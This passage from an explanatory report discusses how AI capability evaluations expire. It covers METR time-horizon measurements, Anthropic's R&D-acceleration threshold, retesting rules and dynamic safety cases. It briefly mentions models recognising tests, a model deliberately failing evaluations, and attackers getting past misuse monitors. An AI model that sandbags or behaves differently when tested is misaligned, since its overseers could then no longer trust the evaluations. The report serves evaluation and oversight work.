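Growth could also keep accelerating if AI systems do more of the research on their successors. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 20% less time than the one before. A fourfold margin then lasts 7.2 months instead of eight, but a 64-fold margin lasts about 15 months instead of 24. Forecasts that look several doublings ahead therefore depend much more on the assumption of steady growth.

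### Benchmark hours and real work

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the opposite objection, that METR's measurements greatly overstate what AI does in practice and how fast it improves. He uses internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. An extrapolation from benchmarks gives lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the 80% length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

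OpenAI's figures show that the speed of growth depends on the success rate chosen. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which METR also uses, through each month's two points gives the following doubling times.

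| Success rate | Implied doubling time | Life of a fourfold margin, before retesting time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.2 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 10 months |
| 80% | 19 months | 37 months |

These figures are rough, because each curve has only two points and the 80% row extrapolates to tasks of less than 20 minutes. They still suggest why Naam can find slow growth while others find rapid growth. A developer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a high success rate, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success in four. The top row is therefore more relevant to misuse. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat benchmark hours as hours of real work, but it doesn't show that a result about dangerous ability will stay valid for longer.

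### A claim that had almost no margin

A claim can expire before anyone has finished checking it. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. It invited METR to examine the claim, and METR spent 11 weeks doing so. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by more than 60% in that time.

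METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so AI alone may account for slightly less than a doubling. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The range includes values above and below the threshold, so the findings don't show whether she is right or whether the August claim was true when Anthropic made it. But a developer this close to a threshold has no margin left, so it should already have the stronger safeguards ready.

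Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement and would find it hard to tell when the new estimate has gone out of date.

### What the retest rules require

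Developers and governments have set rules for repeating assessments, some tied to dates and others to changes. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 requires regular risk reports. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework mainly ties reassessment to changes in models and how people can use them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, uses both dates and changes. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

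| Rule | Tied to a date | Tied to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report every three to six months | Further analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI's framework | No fixed interval | New frontier models, and changes in deployment that make an earlier assessment inapplicable |
| EU code of practice | Report on the most capable models updated at least every six months, with exceptions | Update when there is good reason to think that the earlier justification no longer holds |
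| Illinois | Audit every year from 2028 | None in the audit schedule itself |

A developer can rearrange the expiry formula to calculate the margin needed for a given interval. As before, the calculation allows six weeks to retest and respond.

| Time between retests | Margin needed if ability doubles every 4 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2× | 2.4× | 2.9× |
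| 6 months | 3.7× | 4.2× | 5.9× |
| 12 months | 10× | 13× | 25× |

A six-month interval is reasonable for a developer with a sixfold margin, but too long for one with a twofold margin. None of the four rules makes the interval depend on the margin in this way. A yearly interval needs such a large margin that Illinois's yearly audits can't replace retesting by the developer. The audits may still help check whether the developer followed its own rules, since a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its models.

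Rules tied to changes catch new models promptly, but somebody has to recognise the change as important. A better harness published by an outsider doesn't appear in the developer's release records. The EU code's broader condition should cover this case, because a higher score for the same model undermines the earlier justification. But it still depends on the developer noticing the new score and admitting that it matters, whereas an expiry date is harder to overlook. The developer also needs to coordinate its checks on probes and evaluations, since an update that could make a probe stale should also trigger a review of old evaluation results.

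The rules also need to specify what counts as a retest. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. METR called this evaluation preliminary and said it wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies still decide whether to grant such access while governments work out the requirements for independent audits. A company could meet a retesting deadline with a shorter or easier test than the one it used before, and the public would learn little about whether the old result still holds.

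### Safety cases that can be updated

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other industries usually write one before deployment and seldom change it afterwards. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) propose keeping the argument up to date with two methods borrowed from self-driving cars. The developer writes the argument in a form that lets software check whether it still matches the current state of the AI system. The developer also attaches measurements, called safety performance indicators, to individual claims, so that if a measurement crosses its limit, people know which claim to review.

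Suppose a developer claims that none of its models can complete cyberattacks that would take an expert 40 hours. The longest measured horizon is 10 hours. The safety case might include these indicators, with invented limits:

| Assumption | Indicator | Limit that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| No model is close to 40 hours | Horizon of each new internal or public model | 15 hours |
| Testers have drawn out nearly all the ability | Improvement from the best new harness | 1.25 times |
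| Test items haven't leaked | Number of items for which a model can reproduce the answer | 1 |
| Models rarely recognise the test | Share of runs in which the reasoning mentions testing | 5% |
| Ability doubles no faster than every four months | Latest estimate of the doubling time | 3.5 months |

The fourfold margin initially gives the result a useful life of 6.5 months. Three months later, somebody builds a harness that raises the same model's horizon to 15 hours. The margin falls to 2.7 and the useful life to 4.2 months from the original test, so the developer has just over one month left instead of three and a half. If nothing had linked the harness to the claim, the team that built the harness might have reported better performance while the safety team kept the old expiry date.

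*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to safeguards such as monitors. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, and a quantitative model converts this into an estimate of risk. The developer can repeat the calculation during deployment as attacks become easier.

Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original reasoning in a safety case still has to be right, even if the case can be updated. The indicators can also fail. On the contractor platforms where Anthropic's classifiers and their log were off, the count of flags would have been zero, which would look like good news. The developer therefore needs to test the indicators and should treat missing data as a reason for review.

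### The cost of frequent retesting

Frequent retests take a lot of time and labor. METR adapts the harness on a small set of tasks, then makes six attempts at each task in a larger set, or about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but software and tasks often break and the runs have to start again. Several people then review the runs that may involve cheating. METR says it lacks the capacity to cover every notable model, and its May list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

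The formula for the cheapest interval between monitor tests can help weigh this cost against the harm from relying on an expired result, but it leaves out the wear on the test. Each use gives developers another chance to learn what scores well on its items, and may expose the items to a company that trains models. METR tries to limit this exposure by using only providers that keep no data from its private tasks. Replacing worn items is slow, because someone has to write new tasks and estimate how long people need to complete them. Language models can help find faulty items, but they aren't yet good at inventing new tests. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful.

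A developer can reduce both problems by retesting in two stages. Suppose it has 120 private tasks and retires 30 after each full test. Monthly full tests would use them up in four months, while a full test every six months would make them last two years. Between full tests, the developer can give each new model the retired tasks, which don't need replacing. Leaked tasks tend to make a model look more capable, so a score that stays low is fairly good evidence that dangerous ability hasn't risen much, provided the model isn't deliberately failing. If the score rises, the developer can't tell a leak from a real gain and should use 30 fresh tasks to find out. This shortcut doesn't work for tests of good behaviour, because a model that has seen the old questions may pass them and still behave badly on new ones.
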